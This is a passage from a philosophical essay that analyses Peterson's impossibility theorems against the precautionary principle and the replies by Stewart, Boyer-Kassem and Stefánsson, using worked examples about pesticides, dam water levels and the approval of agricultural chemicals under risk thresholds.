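- If $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are equally likely, then $C(\{X,Y\})=\{X,Y\}$.

His version of covariance covers any act Y that is likelier to yield *q* than *p*, where *p* is the only acceptable choice between the two. If Y′ is the act that results from exchanging *p* and *q*, then $C(\{Y,Y'\})=\{Y'\}$. In the pesticide case Y′ is X, so the two conditions together require

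$$C(\{X,Y\})=\{X,Y\} \quad\text{and}\quad C(\{X,Y\})=\{X\}.$$

A choice function gives one answer for each menu, so none can satisfy both conditions. The proof doesn't even assume that an acceptable act stays acceptable when other acts are removed from the menu, which is one of the mildest consistency requirements in choice theory.

Stewart was answering the charge that Peterson's assumptions exclude the cases where people most want precaution, those where likelihoods are very poorly known or values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), a reply that mostly concerns the second theorem, Boyer-Kassem accepts that people could in principle rank likelihoods if they had more information. But he thinks some outcomes might stay incomparable in value however much anyone learned, and he doubts that Peterson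 could extend his argument to them.

Peterson had sketched an extension that relied on the rule that if two options are incomparable and one is permissible, so is the other. He admitted that this rule was controversial, and Stewart shows that it fails for some natural choice functions. In the earlier spraying example, spraying every field and spraying half are incomparable because each beats the other on one of the defensible rankings. Yet when all three options are on the menu, spraying every field is permissible and spraying half isn't. Even without these counterexamples, a conflict between precaution and such a doubtful rule would have been a weak objection to precaution. Theorem 1 avoids the problem by covering every choice function, however it treats incomparable options.

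The theorem requires little information. X and Y end in catastrophe in exactly the same states, so the regulator knows that their chances of catastrophe are equal even if she has no idea what those chances are. The only other judgments she has to make are that mechanism A is likelier than mechanism B and that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000.

But she does need those two. If she can't say which mechanism is likelier, covariance doesn't apply and the contradiction disappears. If every probability assignment remains open, no possible event counts as likelier than another that excludes it, so covariance never applies and PP(α) leads to no contradiction. Theorem 1, like Stefánsson's theorems, therefore doesn't apply under complete ignorance.

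Incommensurability provides a similar but narrower defence of PP(α). If *p* were the extinction of a species and *q* were 1,000 deaths, a regulator might reasonably refuse to call either worse, and covariance would again not apply. To protect PP(α) in general, she would have to refuse for every pair of catastrophes. It is hard to see how she could when two catastrophes differ only in that one causes ten times as many deaths.

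### Which condition to give up

Boyer-Kassem replies that someone who accepts precaution and rejects one of Peterson's other conditions is merely "inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". He is referring to the Archimedean condition, which lets ordinary benefits offset a risk of catastrophe. An advocate of precaution may never have believed that condition. The reply seems much weaker against covariance, which in the pesticide case requires only that people want the worst catastrophes to be less likely. People who want catastrophes in general to be less likely presumably want that too.

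Maximin violates covariance here because it ranks two pesticides equally when they share the worst outcome *q*. But maximin can't be used to defend PP(α), because it would also rank a pesticide with a 10% chance of *q* equally with one that has a 1% chance, and the preference clause favours the safer one.

A subtler objection to covariance is that it assumes an outcome is equally bad in whichever state it occurs. For example, the deaths under mechanism A might be among farm workers who had agreed to the risk, and those under mechanism B among children. The regulator should then use different letters for the two outcomes, and exchanging *p* and *q* no longer turns Y into X. This is a fair point about how to describe outcomes, but the contradiction remains wherever the same people are at risk from both mechanisms.

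The indifference clause would still face a problem if covariance were rejected. If two pesticides have the same 10% chance of *p*, in the same states, but one gives a larger harvest whenever it is harmless, the clause makes them equally good. The 2006 version of dominance, as Boyer-Kassem quotes it, allows this tie because it forbids only a preference for the worse pesticide. But Peterson later stated a stronger version, which requires preferring an act that is never worse and sometimes better. The indifference clause contradicts that version, and few people would want to defend the tie.

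So the clause looks like the condition to drop, and nothing in the case for precaution seems to require it. Boyer-Kassem quotes Peterson's account of the underlying intuition, which is that people should avoid a terrible enough outcome if they can, however much they give up by doing so. That supports preferring the act with the lower chance of catastrophe, but it gives no reason to call two acts equally good when their chances are the same. Someone who always takes the drug less likely to kill her can still consider side effects when two drugs are equally likely to kill her.

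Stewart more or less concedes this in a note. He argues that any stronger precautionary principle would plausibly imply something very much like PP(α) wherever the relevant likelihoods can be compared. But he adds that the indifference clause may be an exception, since an advocate may appeal to other considerations when the likelihoods are equal.

Even the preference clause is less minimal than this suggests. Maximin doesn't imply it, and neither does Buchak's risk-weighted rule, which allows a large enough benefit to justify a higher chance of catastrophe. Her rule also ranks pesticide X above pesticide Y. With the squared weights, and with utility equal to minus the number of deaths, X is worth about −369 and Y about −1,737.

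### What remains without the indifference clause

Suppose an advocate keeps the preference clause and drops the other. Whether it still conflicts with covariance depends on what an exchange of outcomes can do to the chance of catastrophe:

- If both outcomes are catastrophic, the total chance of catastrophe stays the same, so the preference clause gives no verdict.
- If neither is catastrophic, the chance also stays the same, with the same result.
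- If only the worse one is catastrophic, the exchange lowers the chance of catastrophe, and both conditions favour the new act.

These conditions never conflict over a single exchange, but they might still conflict through a chain of comparisons once transitivity is restored. A single rule that satisfies every condition is enough to exclude this. Under one such rule, the regulator chooses the act with the lowest probability of catastrophe and, if several tie, the one among them with the highest expected utility. Stewart attributes a similar model to Paul Bartha and his coauthors, in which the chooser avoids catastrophe first and maximises expected utility second.

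This rule produces a weak order, and it satisfies the preference clause by construction. It satisfies covariance because every exchange that condition covers either lowers the chance of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged while raising expected utility. It also satisfies the 2006 version of dominance, because an act that is at least as good as another in every state can't have a higher chance of catastrophe, and if the chances are equal, it can't have lower expected utility. For the two pesticides, the rule picks X.

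The rule as stated needs a single probability assignment, but the contradiction doesn't return when the likelihood ranking is incomplete. A regulator with a set of assignments could average enough of them to preserve every strict comparison in her ranking, then apply the rule to the average.

Without the indifference clause, the conditions of the first theorem are consistent. Peterson claims in his abstract that "no version" of the precautionary principle can reasonably apply to decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. The first theorem falls far short of establishing this, so his argument depends on the second.

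### Rules that ignore how bad a catastrophe is

The first theorem refutes any rule that sorts outcomes into catastrophic and not catastrophic and treats acts with equal chances of catastrophe as equally good. For example, an agency might rank dam designs only by the yearly chance of a failure that kills at least 1,000 people. Its ranking violates covariance whenever two designs have the same chance of such a failure but one is more likely to drown a city than a village.

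The agency could add another cut-off at 10,000 deaths, but the same problem would arise above it. Two designs might have equal chances of reaching each cut-off, with one more likely to kill 90,000 people and the other more likely to kill 10,000. To satisfy covariance, the agency has to let every difference in badness count, if only to break ties.

That is a weak requirement, and the preference clause has a worse fault that the theorem doesn't cover. Compare a pesticide that has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 deaths a year with one that has a 9% chance of causing 10,000. Under the preference clause, the regulator must license the second, even though its expected toll is 900 deaths a year, compared with 100 for the first. She would have to do the same if the 9% were a chance of human extinction. Exchanging outcomes can't turn one pesticide into the other, so covariance doesn't rule out this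 choice, and the rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first requires it. The objection to ignoring severity here has to be that the result is bad, since the choice involves no inconsistency.

An advocate can avoid this verdict by applying the preference clause only when the catastrophes are equally bad. Peterson's 2007 statement of precaution has this restriction and no indifference clause, and the difference version has the same restriction. According to Stefánsson, Steel accepts the difference version as a consequence of his own precautionary principle, so at least one prominent defender endorses it. But any rule that satisfies the full preference clause, such as the rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first, also satisfies these weaker versions. Covariance, dominance and a weak order therefore can't refute them, and Peterson needed a further premise about trading risks of catastrophe against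 ordinary benefits.

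## Peterson's second theorem: small increases in risk that add up

Peterson's second theorem adds the premise that ordinary benefits can offset some increase in the risk of catastrophe. The theorem concerns the three statements of precaution weaker than PP(α). Boyer-Kassem points out that PP(β) and PP(γ) each imply PP(δ), the difference version, so refuting PP(δ) is enough to refute all three. Peterson thought PP(δ) too weak for any advocate of precaution to reject.

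### The three provisos

Under the difference version, a chooser should prefer the act that is less likely to end in catastrophe, provided that:

- the two possible catastrophes are equally bad,
- neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely, and
- the riskier act is "sufficiently more likely" to end in catastrophe than the safer one.

The preference clause of PP(α) has none of these provisos, and each one added removes more of its verdicts. In the table, X always has the lower chance of catastrophe, and in the last three rows X and Y risk the same catastrophe.

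| Chance of catastrophe | Preference clause alone | Equally bad | Also not negligible | Also sufficiently different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 9% (10,000 deaths); Y: 10% (1,000 deaths) | prefer X | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| X: one in a billion; Y: two in a billion | prefer X | prefer X | no verdict | no verdict |
| X: 5%; Y: 5.1% | prefer X | prefer X | prefer X | no verdict |
| X: 5%; Y: 10% | prefer X | prefer X | prefer X | prefer X |

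With the proviso about equal badness, the regulator no longer has to license the pesticide that might kill 10,000 people a year.

The proviso about negligible likelihoods reflects risk analysts' *de minimis* principle, which lets people ignore a risk below some very low likelihood. The principle has critics, but Boyer-Kassem notes that regulatory agencies use it and that without it precaution might apply to any far-fetched outcome, which would be paralysing. Because the proviso covers both acts, the difference version doesn't rank an act with a 50% chance of catastrophe against an act with none, although any advocate of precaution would prefer the safe act. But Peterson offers the difference version only as a consequence of the precautionary principle, so an advocate can have further views about the cases it leaves out.

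The proviso about sufficient differences matters most for the theorem. Stefánsson explains that without some such proviso, any increase in the risk of catastrophe, however small, could outweigh any benefit, even if the catastrophe remained very unlikely. Most defenders of precaution want to avoid that absolutism. They can do so by ignoring small differences in risk, as this proviso does, or by accepting any risk below a fixed limit, as the threshold version does.

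Peterson deliberately leaves "sufficiently" vague. Stefánsson makes it more definite with two benchmark likelihoods. One is the level at which a catastrophe stops being negligibly unlikely, and the other is sufficiently higher. A difference in likelihood is sufficient if it is at least as large as the gap between them. In Stewart's version, the benchmark may depend on the starting level of risk, so a sufficient increase could, for example, be one that doubles the risk.

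When all three provisos hold, ordinary benefits make no difference. If 5% and 10% are sufficiently far apart, the chooser must prefer the act with the 5% risk, no matter how good or likely the riskier act's other outcomes are.

### The Archimedean condition

Peterson illustrates the Archimedean condition, his condition on trade-offs, with a headache, a fever and death. If a fever becomes more likely relative to a headache, a patient's prospects become slightly worse. Under the condition, some reduction in the chance of death would exactly make up for this. Peterson grants that people may be unable to carry out such a trade-off in practice, but he thinks the condition still expresses an ideal of rationality.

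Boyer-Kassem gives a numerical illustration, adapted from Steel:

| Outcome | Original chance | Modified chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | 25% | 15% |
| Gain of 5 | 25% | 35% |
| Loss of 5 | 25% | 35% |
| Loss of 10 | 25% | 15% |

Suppose the loss of 10 is the catastrophe. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 lowers the expected gain by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 raises it by the same amount, so the expected gain is zero in both columns. The condition doesn't require such numbers, since Peterson states it for people who can only rank outcomes and likelihoods.

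Stefánsson states an equivalent condition in the opposite direction, which is easier to use in the proof. Moving from the modified probabilities to the original ones raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 25%, but also raises the chance of the best outcome.

The table already shows how this could conflict with precaution. If a difference of ten points is sufficient, the difference version favours the modified probabilities, whereas the calculation makes the two columns equally good. One comparison is then enough for a contradiction. Stewart's second theorem assumes that at least one trade of this size is acceptable. An advocate of precaution can reply that she accepts only trades involving smaller risks. Stefánsson answers this by deriving the contradiction from small trades alone.

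### From four premises to three

Peterson's second theorem states that no ranking of acts can satisfy all four of the following:

- the difference version of precaution,
- the Archimedean condition,
- dominance, in its weaker 2006 form, and
- a weak order.

Stefánsson's Proposition 1 derives a contradiction from weaker assumptions. It doesn't use dominance, and it requires the ordering of acts to be transitive but not complete. The argument therefore still applies to a regulator who can't compare some pairs of acts, as long as she can make the comparisons used in the proof.

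Stefánsson also weakens the Archimedean condition. Steel had objected that people who reason in rough categories, such as "good" and "excellent", cannot say exactly what offsets a risk. The new condition, Weak Archimedes, requires only that some "(nonnegligible)" increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe can be "at least counterbalanced" by making a better ordinary outcome more likely relative to a worse one. The riskier act must be at least as good as the safer one, but the two need not be equally good.

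This is easier to accept. A patient may not be able to say exactly what increase in the chance of recovery would make up for a slightly more dangerous operation, but may still be sure that some large increase would be enough. Stefánsson's own example is research on artificial intelligence, which many scholars have warned could lead to catastrophe. Most people who know of these warnings still support the research because of benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses.

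### The proof

Suppose an agency has to set the water level behind an ageing dam. A higher level makes the region more likely to have ample water in a drought, but also makes the dam more likely to fail. Dam failure is the only catastrophe, and the agency counts a difference of three percentage points in its probability as sufficient.

| Level | Dam fails | Ample water | Water shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
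| Low | 4% | 20% | 76% |
| Medium | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| High | 6% | 60% | 34% |
| Full | 7% | 80% | 13% |

Each step up adds one point to the chance that the dam fails and 20 points to the chance of ample water. Suppose the agency finds each of these trades acceptable, in the sense of Weak Archimedes. Then Medium is at least as good as Low, High is at least as good as Medium, and Full is at least as good as High. By transitivity, Full is at least as good as Low.

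But the difference version favours Low over Full. The catastrophe is the same in both cases, neither 4% nor 7% is negligible, and the difference is three percentage points. The agency can't consistently hold both that Full is at least as good as Low and that Low is better than Full.

With $X_0$ to $X_3$ for the four levels, $\succsim$ for "at least as good as" and $\succ$ for "better than", the argument is:

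$$X_3\succsim X_2,\quad X_2\succsim X_1,\quad X_1\succsim X_0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; X_3\succsim X_0,\qquad\text{but}\qquad X_0\succ X_3.$$

The contradiction follows whether or not each step's gain exactly offsets its loss. If ample water is worth 100, a shortage 0 and a dam failure −1,000, each step gains 20 and loses 10, so every increase is strictly better. If a failure is worth −2,000, each step gains 20 and loses 20, so all four levels tie in expected utility. The contradiction would also follow if the agency had no utilities and simply judged each step acceptable.

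Stefánsson's general proof represents an act as a list of its possible outcomes, from the best, *a*, to the catastrophe, *p*. Superscripts count the states in which the act yields an outcome. So $p^2$ means that the act could end in *p* in two different ways, not that the catastrophe is twice as bad. For any act $X$, Weak Archimedes supplies a second act $X'$ that is at least as good, even though both *a* and *p* are more likely under it:

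$$X=[a,b,\dots,c,p],\qquad X'=[a^j,b^k,\dots,c^l,p^m].$$

He then applies the condition to $X'$, and to each act that results, until the chance of *p* is sufficiently higher than it was under $X$. By transitivity, the last act is at least as good as $X$, but the difference version implies that $X$ is better.

The proof still works if "sufficient" means something other than a fixed number of points. If the agency only minds when the risk doubles, it can go from 4% to 8% in four steps of one point. The vagueness of "sufficient" doesn't prevent the contradiction either. The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. That paradox depends on the lack of a sharp boundary, but the contradiction here arises even with the boundary set at exactly three points. If the boundary is blurry, the chain of trades can continue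 until the difference is clearly sufficient.

The agency could reject one of the steps, for example by objecting that moving from High to Full brings the total increase in risk since Low to three points. But that step offers the same 20 points of ample water for the same extra point of risk as the step before it. If the agency rejects the step because of that total, its comparison of High and Full depends on a third act, Low.

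### Can the risk rise far enough?

The general proof needs the technical assumption that, unless a catastrophe is already almost certain, some logically possible act would make it sufficiently more likely, even if nobody could carry out that act. For example, if the original act is to use some amount of a chemical, the riskier act might be to use more of it. Stefánsson finds the same assumption implicit in Peterson's argument.

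Stefánsson thinks both defenders and critics of precaution should accept this assumption. If nobody could raise a risk enough to trigger the difference version, precaution would never require anything. Critics have no reason to object, since the assumption is only that whatever counts as a sufficient increase is possible. He adds that someone might still dispute his result by rejecting the assumption.

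The assumption seems harmless as a claim about which acts are possible. If the required difference is three percentage points, it fails for a catastrophe that is already 98% likely, but the proof can start from a lower risk. However, the proof also requires a chain of acceptable trades that leads to the riskier act, and the existence of that act doesn't guarantee such a chain.

### Steps that shrink

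Suppose the agency starts from Low, at 4%, and accepts an increase of one point in return for more water. At 5%, it finds that ordinary benefits can offset an increase of only half a point, then a quarter of a point, and so on. At every stage some increase is acceptable, but the total never reaches two points:

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=2.$$

The risk stays below 6%, so the agency never accepts the three-point difference that would produce a contradiction.

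A complete choice rule can behave like this. Suppose the agency sorts acts into bands by their chance of catastrophe, with one band for chances of at least 3% but less than 6%, the next for at least 6% but less than 9%, and so on. It prefers any act in a lower band to any act in a higher one, and within a band it prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

This rule satisfies the difference version, because acts whose risks differ by three points or more always fall into different bands. It is transitive, and it satisfies Weak Archimedes if the increase in risk may be as small as one likes. Since no band includes its upper limit, a small enough increase stays in the same band, and a large enough shift from a shortage to ample water can outweigh it. A riskier act also remains possible, as the technical assumption requires. So these conditions are consistent if the acceptable increases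 can shrink without limit.

Stefánsson's notation allows steps that raise the risk by less and less. An act gains at least one more state that ends in catastrophe at each step, and he assumes that some number of additional states is enough to make the catastrophe sufficiently more likely. But the added states might be less and less likely, or the act might gain so many good states at the same time that the share of bad ones hardly rises. To rule this out, he would have to assume that the chain of acceptable trades itself makes the catastrophe sufficiently more likely. That is a stronger claim than the one he defends as innocent, and a defender of precaution has more reason to dispute it.

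Adding the word "nonnegligible" to the formal statement of Weak Archimedes would also close the gap. The word currently appears only in the informal statement. Stefánsson shows how to add it, by requiring each increase to be at least as large as the smallest nonnegligible likelihood. He leaves it out because he takes his result to hold for every instance of the weaker condition. The rule with bands suggests that he needs this requirement or some other minimum on the size of the increases.

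With the word restored, the proof works. If 0.1 points is the smallest increase that isn't negligible, the agency reaches a three-point difference in at most 30 steps. The rule with bands now violates Weak Archimedes, because at 5.95% an increase of 0.1 points would move the act into the next band, and the rule forbids that move whatever the benefit.

The minimum can be extremely small. If it is 0.001 points, the chain needs at most 3,000 steps. So anyone who keeps transitivity and the difference version must accept that somewhere between 4% and 7% there is an act for which no ordinary benefit could justify an extra 0.001 points of risk. The same holds for any smaller increase, although the act may be different. The proviso about sufficient differences was meant to avoid this absolutism. A defender can accept bands, but she has to explain why no ordinary benefit could justify moving from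 5.9% to 6.1% when one could justify moving from 3.1% to 5.9%.

None of this matters for someone who would accept the agency's three trades. Each trade increases the risk by a full point, and the contradiction follows from accepting all three, without any general claim about every level of risk.

The minimum also doesn't matter in Peterson's 2007 restatement, which omits "nonnegligible" from the Archimedean condition. He also drops the proviso about sufficient differences from his statement of precaution, so any reduction in the chance of an equally bad catastrophe makes an act better. This is directly contradicted when a reduction exactly offsets a loss of ordinary benefits, because the two acts are then equally good. The proof needs a chain, and so steps of some minimum size, only because of the proviso that makes the difference version more moderate.

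### Giving up transitivity

A defender could accept each small trade and the difference version but deny that preferences must be transitive. Stefánsson says that requiring a good decision rule to be transitive is relatively uncontroversial, and he mentions two arguments for the requirement.

One is the money-pump argument, for which he cites a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Suppose the reservoir is at Full. Because the agency prefers Low to Full, it should be willing to pay, perhaps a million dollars, to change to Low. It then accepts changes from Low to Medium, Medium to High, and High to Full, because it judges each new level at least as good as the last. The reservoir is now back at Full, the agency has lost a million dollars, and its preferences allow it to pay again.

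The agency might foresee this and stop at High. If the levels tie in each small step, it can stop there without acting against any preference, because it may keep either of two options it finds equally good. The argument is stronger when each increase in water is strictly better, since the agency must then refuse a change it prefers. Even so, the money pump shows only that intransitive preferences can be expensive to act on, not which of the agency's comparisons is wrong.

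The other argument, which Stefánsson takes from the philosopher John Broome, is that a decision rule should choose what is better, and that betterness is transitive. If one water level is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, it is hard to understand how the third could be better than the first, just as it would be with "heavier" in place of "better".

The philosopher Larry Temkin disputes this in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). He describes sequences of lives in which the first life contains a short period of torture. In each later life the pain is slightly milder but lasts much longer, and each life seems worse than the one before it. The last life contains only a minor annoyance, such as regular mosquito bites, over an enormous span of time, and most people think it better than the life with torture. Temkin suggests that the considerations that matter in a comparison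 may depend on which alternatives are being compared. A much longer duration can outweigh a small reduction in pain, but perhaps no duration of mosquito bites would be worse than torture.

That would give the difference version a principled basis. The agency weighs the risk of catastrophe against the supply of water when two acts have nearly the same risk, but considers only the risk when the difference is large. On this view, the agency's four judgements could all be correct, and we would have no reason to expect the three small comparisons to determine the large one.

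Temkin's view is an attractive defence because the judgements in the reservoir case do have this structure. But someone confident that betterness is transitive will take his examples to show that at least one judgement in the sequence is mistaken, and people's intuitions about very long times and very small probabilities are not especially reliable.

It might help to give up transitivity only for indifference. Someone who can't taste a single grain of sugar may be indifferent between any two cups of coffee that differ by one grain, but still prefer an unsweetened cup to a very sweet one. Similarly, the agency could be indifferent between neighbouring levels but not between Low and Full. This works only if the neighbouring levels tie. If each increase in water is strictly better, the agency's strict preferences form a cycle, in which Full beats High, High beats Medium, Medium beats Low and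 Low beats Full.

Stefánsson notes that his result also rules out a weaker requirement, acyclicity, under which a chain of acts, each at least as good as the one before, can't end in an act worse than the first. In the strict cycle, every level is worse than some other level, so his kind of decision rule selects none of them. If the levels in each small step are equally good, only Full is worse than another level, and the rule selects the other three.

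The agency could use a choice function of the kind Stewart describes, which always returns at least one act. Suppose it first removes every option at least three points riskier than the safest option on the menu, then picks the remaining option with the highest expected utility. With a dam failure valued at −1,000, the agency removes Full and picks High from the four levels. Given only Low and Full, it picks Low, as the difference version requires. When it compares neighbouring levels, it accepts each small increase in risk.

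But the choice now depends on options that the agency will not take. If Low becomes unavailable, the safest remaining level is Medium, at 5%. Full is only two percentage points riskier, so the agency no longer removes it and picks it instead of High. Someone who wants a fuller reservoir could cause this by getting Low removed from the list. It could also happen unintentionally if each review considers only the current level and those above it. The rule would then allow the risk to rise from one review to the next, which is a strange result for a precautionary principle.

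## Thresholds of acceptable risk across many decisions

Stefánsson considers a fixed limit on the likelihood of catastrophe as an alternative to the difference version. Such a limit would stop risk from drifting upwards from one review to the next. His threshold version applies when two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes. If the likelihood of catastrophe is above the limit for one act but not for the other, the chooser should prefer the act within the limit, however small or large the difference between the two likelihoods.

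Suppose the dam agency sets the limit at 5%. Low (4%) and Medium (5%) are within the limit, while High (6%) and Full (7%) exceed it. The agency may still accept an extra percentage point of risk to move from Low to Medium, or from High to Full. But it can't accept the move from Medium to High, however much water that would supply.

This breaks the chain of small trades that caused trouble for the difference version. The agency can use the earlier rule with only two bands, one for acts within the limit and one for the rest. With a dam failure valued at −1,000, the agency would put Medium first, then Low, Full and High, and that ranking is transitive.

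Neither version implies the other. Suppose the agency counts three percentage points as a sufficient difference. The threshold version then favours a risk of 4.9% over one of 5.1%, but the difference version does not rank them. The difference version favours a risk of 8% over one of 20%, but the threshold version does not rank them because both exceed the limit. An advocate of precaution can therefore accept the threshold version alone, so Stefánsson thinks Peterson was wrong to call the difference version too weak for any advocate to reject. But such an advocate needs another rule for cases where every option exceeds the limit, since the agency still has to choose.

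Someone also has to set the probability threshold, and Wareham and Nardini have suggested that the public do so through deliberation. *Precaution, threshold risk and public deliberation* (2019) objects that their proposal assumes the acceptability of a risk depends entirely on its probability. The threshold version can meet part of this objection. It compares only catastrophes that are equally bad, so an agency could set a stricter limit for worse ones, but ordinary benefits still can't affect whether an act is within the limit.

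### Acts exactly at the limit

Medium's risk is exactly 5%, so any increase takes it over the limit, and no benefit can make up for that. This contradicts Weak Archimedes, under which some increase in risk can be offset whatever the starting point. The conflict doesn't involve a chain of trades or any assumption about transitivity.

A theorem that relied on this conflict would be too easy, because anyone who believes in a limit already thinks that acts at the limit are special. Stefánsson therefore weakens the condition again. Under Weak Archimedes 2, better ordinary prospects can counterbalance or outweigh some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, unless that likelihood started exactly at the limit.

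The exception is very narrow. At 4.99%, the agency must still find some increase acceptable, although it can't be more than 0.01 points. Stefánsson's formal statement again omits the word "nonnegligible". If he included it, and 0.1 points were the smallest nonnegligible increase, the agency couldn't accept any nonnegligible increase from 4.95%, and the threshold version would contradict Weak Archimedes 2 as well. Without the word, the threshold version, Weak Archimedes 2 and transitivity are all compatible, so the case against a limit needs another premise.

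### Boston, Miami and plans with several parts

Someone deciding whether to live in Boston or Miami might compare them season by season. If she prefers Boston in every season, it seems she should prefer living in Boston. Stefánsson uses this example to introduce sub-alternative dominance, the principle that plan Q is at least as good as plan P overall if the two plans divide into the same parts and each part of Q is at least as good as the corresponding part of P.

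He calls the respects in which plans can be divided "dimensions", and the part of a plan that falls under one dimension a "sub-alternative". The seasons are dimensions, and living in Miami in summer is a sub-alternative of living in Miami. A plan's sub-alternatives must not overlap, and all of them must come about if the person chooses the plan, though perhaps at different times or places.

The last requirement distinguishes dimensions from events such as warm and cold weather, only one of which will occur. The overall chance of rain is an average of its chance in warm weather and its chance in cold weather, so it can't be higher than both. But if someone carries out every part of a plan, the risks of the parts accumulate, so each part can be within a limit that the whole plan exceeds.

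Sub-alternative dominance isn't reasonable for every plan. On each evening of the year, a person might prefer having a few drinks to having none, yet prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. A night's drinking can cause terrible remorse the next day, and this may become more likely the more nights she has already spent drinking. In Stefánsson's other example, the harm one chemical does depends on whether farmers have also used a second, so a regulator who would accept either chemical alone has good reason to refuse the two together.

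To exclude such cases, he adds condition C, which requires that the relative likelihood and desirability of each part's outcomes be the same whether or not the person carries out the rest of the plan. The drinking example violates the likelihood requirement, and the chemicals example violates the desirability requirement. Sub-alternative dominance applies only to plans that satisfy condition C.

### Two chemicals and a one per cent limit

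Suppose farmers in a region use one chemical on wheat and another on potatoes. In any year, each has a 0.4% chance of poisoning the region's drinking water, the only catastrophe at issue. A manufacturer offers a replacement for each chemical that makes a good harvest more likely but has a 0.7% chance of poisoning the water. The wheat chemicals can reach the water only in an extremely wet year and the potato chemicals only in an extremely dry one, so neither affects the danger from the other. The regulator's limit is 1%.

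| Plan | Risk from wheat | Risk from potatoes | Risk to the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: keep both old chemicals | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Q: approve both replacements | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The regulator considers wheat first. Both chemicals are within the limit, and she judges that the better harvests at least make up for the extra 0.3 points of risk. Weak Archimedes 2 requires her to accept some trade of this kind. She then makes the same judgement about potatoes. Each part of Q is at least as good as the corresponding part of P, and the parts don't interact, so by sub-alternative dominance Q is at least as good as P. But the risk to the region is above 1% under Q and below it under P, so the threshold version favours P:

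$$Q_{\text{wheat}}\succsim P_{\text{wheat}},\quad Q_{\text{potatoes}}\succsim P_{\text{potatoes}}\;\Rightarrow\; Q\succsim P,\qquad\text{but}\qquad P\succ Q.$$

This is Stefánsson's Proposition 2, which states that no decision rule satisfies the threshold version, Weak Archimedes 2 and sub-alternative dominance together. The weather in the example makes the two risks add exactly, but the result doesn't depend on this. If the risks were independent, the totals would be about 0.798% and 1.395%.

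A defender can't avoid the result by giving up transitivity, since the proof doesn't use it. Letting the acceptable increases get progressively smaller doesn't help either, though it was a way to avoid Stefánsson's first proof. Suppose the two old chemicals each have a risk of 0.5%, so that their total is exactly at the 1% limit. Weak Archimedes 2 still applies to each chemical, because 0.5% isn't the limit, but any increase in either risk takes the total above 1%.

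Stefánsson shows in his Proposition 3 that the difference version fails in the same way. Suppose the regulator counts half a percentage point as a sufficient difference. Each replacement adds only 0.3 points, so she can accept it for the sake of the harvest. Together they add 0.6 points, so the difference version requires her to prefer the old chemicals. The difference version conflicts with both transitivity and sub-alternative dominance, while the threshold version conflicts only with sub-alternative dominance. Stefánsson notes that someone might still prefer the difference version because it doesn't directly contradict the original Weak Archimedes.

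### Deciding case by case

Stefánsson concedes that violating sub-alternative dominance may not be inconsistent in most senses, and that supporters of precaution could perhaps accept it. In one of his examples, a rule implies that the US government does enough to prevent environmental catastrophes in each part of the economy, but not in the economy as a whole. This doesn't seem absurd to someone who cares about total risk. The regulator could say that a 0.7% risk was acceptable for wheat only on the assumption that the rest of the region's risk was small.

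But then she can't judge wheat without knowing about potatoes. Stefánsson concludes that she must "simultaneously consider all chemicals for which approval might ever be sought", which is impossible. If she judges each application separately, she may far exceed her limit. Suppose she approves 100 chemicals over the years, each with an independent 0.7% annual risk of catastrophe. Each is within the limit, yet the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 50%.

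A sensible regulator has to look for interactions between chemicals whatever rule she follows. But the threshold version requires her to know about the other chemicals even when they don't interact, while expected utility does not. If poisoned water is worth −10,000 and the improved prospects for each crop are worth 40, each replacement gains 40 and loses 0.003 × 10,000 = 30, for a net gain of 10. Approving both gains 20, so she can decide about wheat without considering potatoes.

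### A shared risk budget

The regulator might divide the 1% limit equally between the two crops. Both old chemicals are within the resulting 0.5% limit, and both replacements exceed it. Her separate decisions now agree with the limit for the region, but she has to give up Weak Archimedes 2. No improvement in the harvest could justify raising a crop's risk above 0.5%, even though that condition makes an exception only for acts at 1%. A defender of precaution may find this a small concession, because if a limit is reasonable for the region, it seems reasonable to derive limits for each crop from it.

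Choosing the shares is difficult. If a new wheat chemical had a 0.6% risk and the potato chemical a 0.3% risk, the total would be within the limit, but the regulator would have to refuse the wheat chemical for exceeding its share. She could let the potato growers transfer their unused share, provided she knew they wouldn't need it later. She also has to guess how many applications will arrive. With ten chemicals, equal shares are 0.1% each, and with 1,000 they are 0.001%. She could avoid guessing by giving each new applicant half of what remained, but later applicants would then face much stricter limits for equally useful products.

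The regulator could also allocate the budget first come, first served. If the limit were 1.2%, it could approve one of the two replacements, for a total of 1.1%, but not both. The manufacturer that applied first would get approval, even if the other product were more valuable.

A price on risk would handle this better. Suppose every manufacturer must show that its product's benefits exceed a charge of 15 for each 0.1 points of risk it adds. Each replacement has a benefit of 40 and a total charge of 45, so the regulator refuses both, and she can consider them separately. At a rate of 10, the total charge for each would be 30, so she would approve both and exceed the limit. The rate that keeps total risk within 1% again depends on what others will propose.

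If she keeps the charge fixed regardless of the total, she satisfies sub-alternative dominance, but the limit no longer affects her decisions and she is doing cost-benefit analysis with a high charge for catastrophe. Stefánsson doubts that provisos other than a fixed limit or a sufficient difference would be faithful to precaution, because they may bring it "too close to standard expected utility maximizing reasoning". A regulator might accept this if the charge is high enough.

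### A limit that varies with the decision

Alternatively, the limit could be higher for larger decisions. If the regulator allowed 1% for one chemical and 2% for two, she could approve both replacements whether she considered them separately or together. Stefánsson accepts that his result doesn't hold if the limit varies enough, though he says a small variation doesn't avoid it. He doubts that a rule whose limit varied so much could be coherent, give practical guidance and avoid being ad hoc.

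The example supports him, because at one percentage point per chemical, the limit for 100 chemicals would be 100%, which rules nothing out. The regulator would also need a way to count decisions. If a manufacturer can apply either once for use on all cereals or separately for wheat, barley and oats, it can triple the permitted risk by applying separately.

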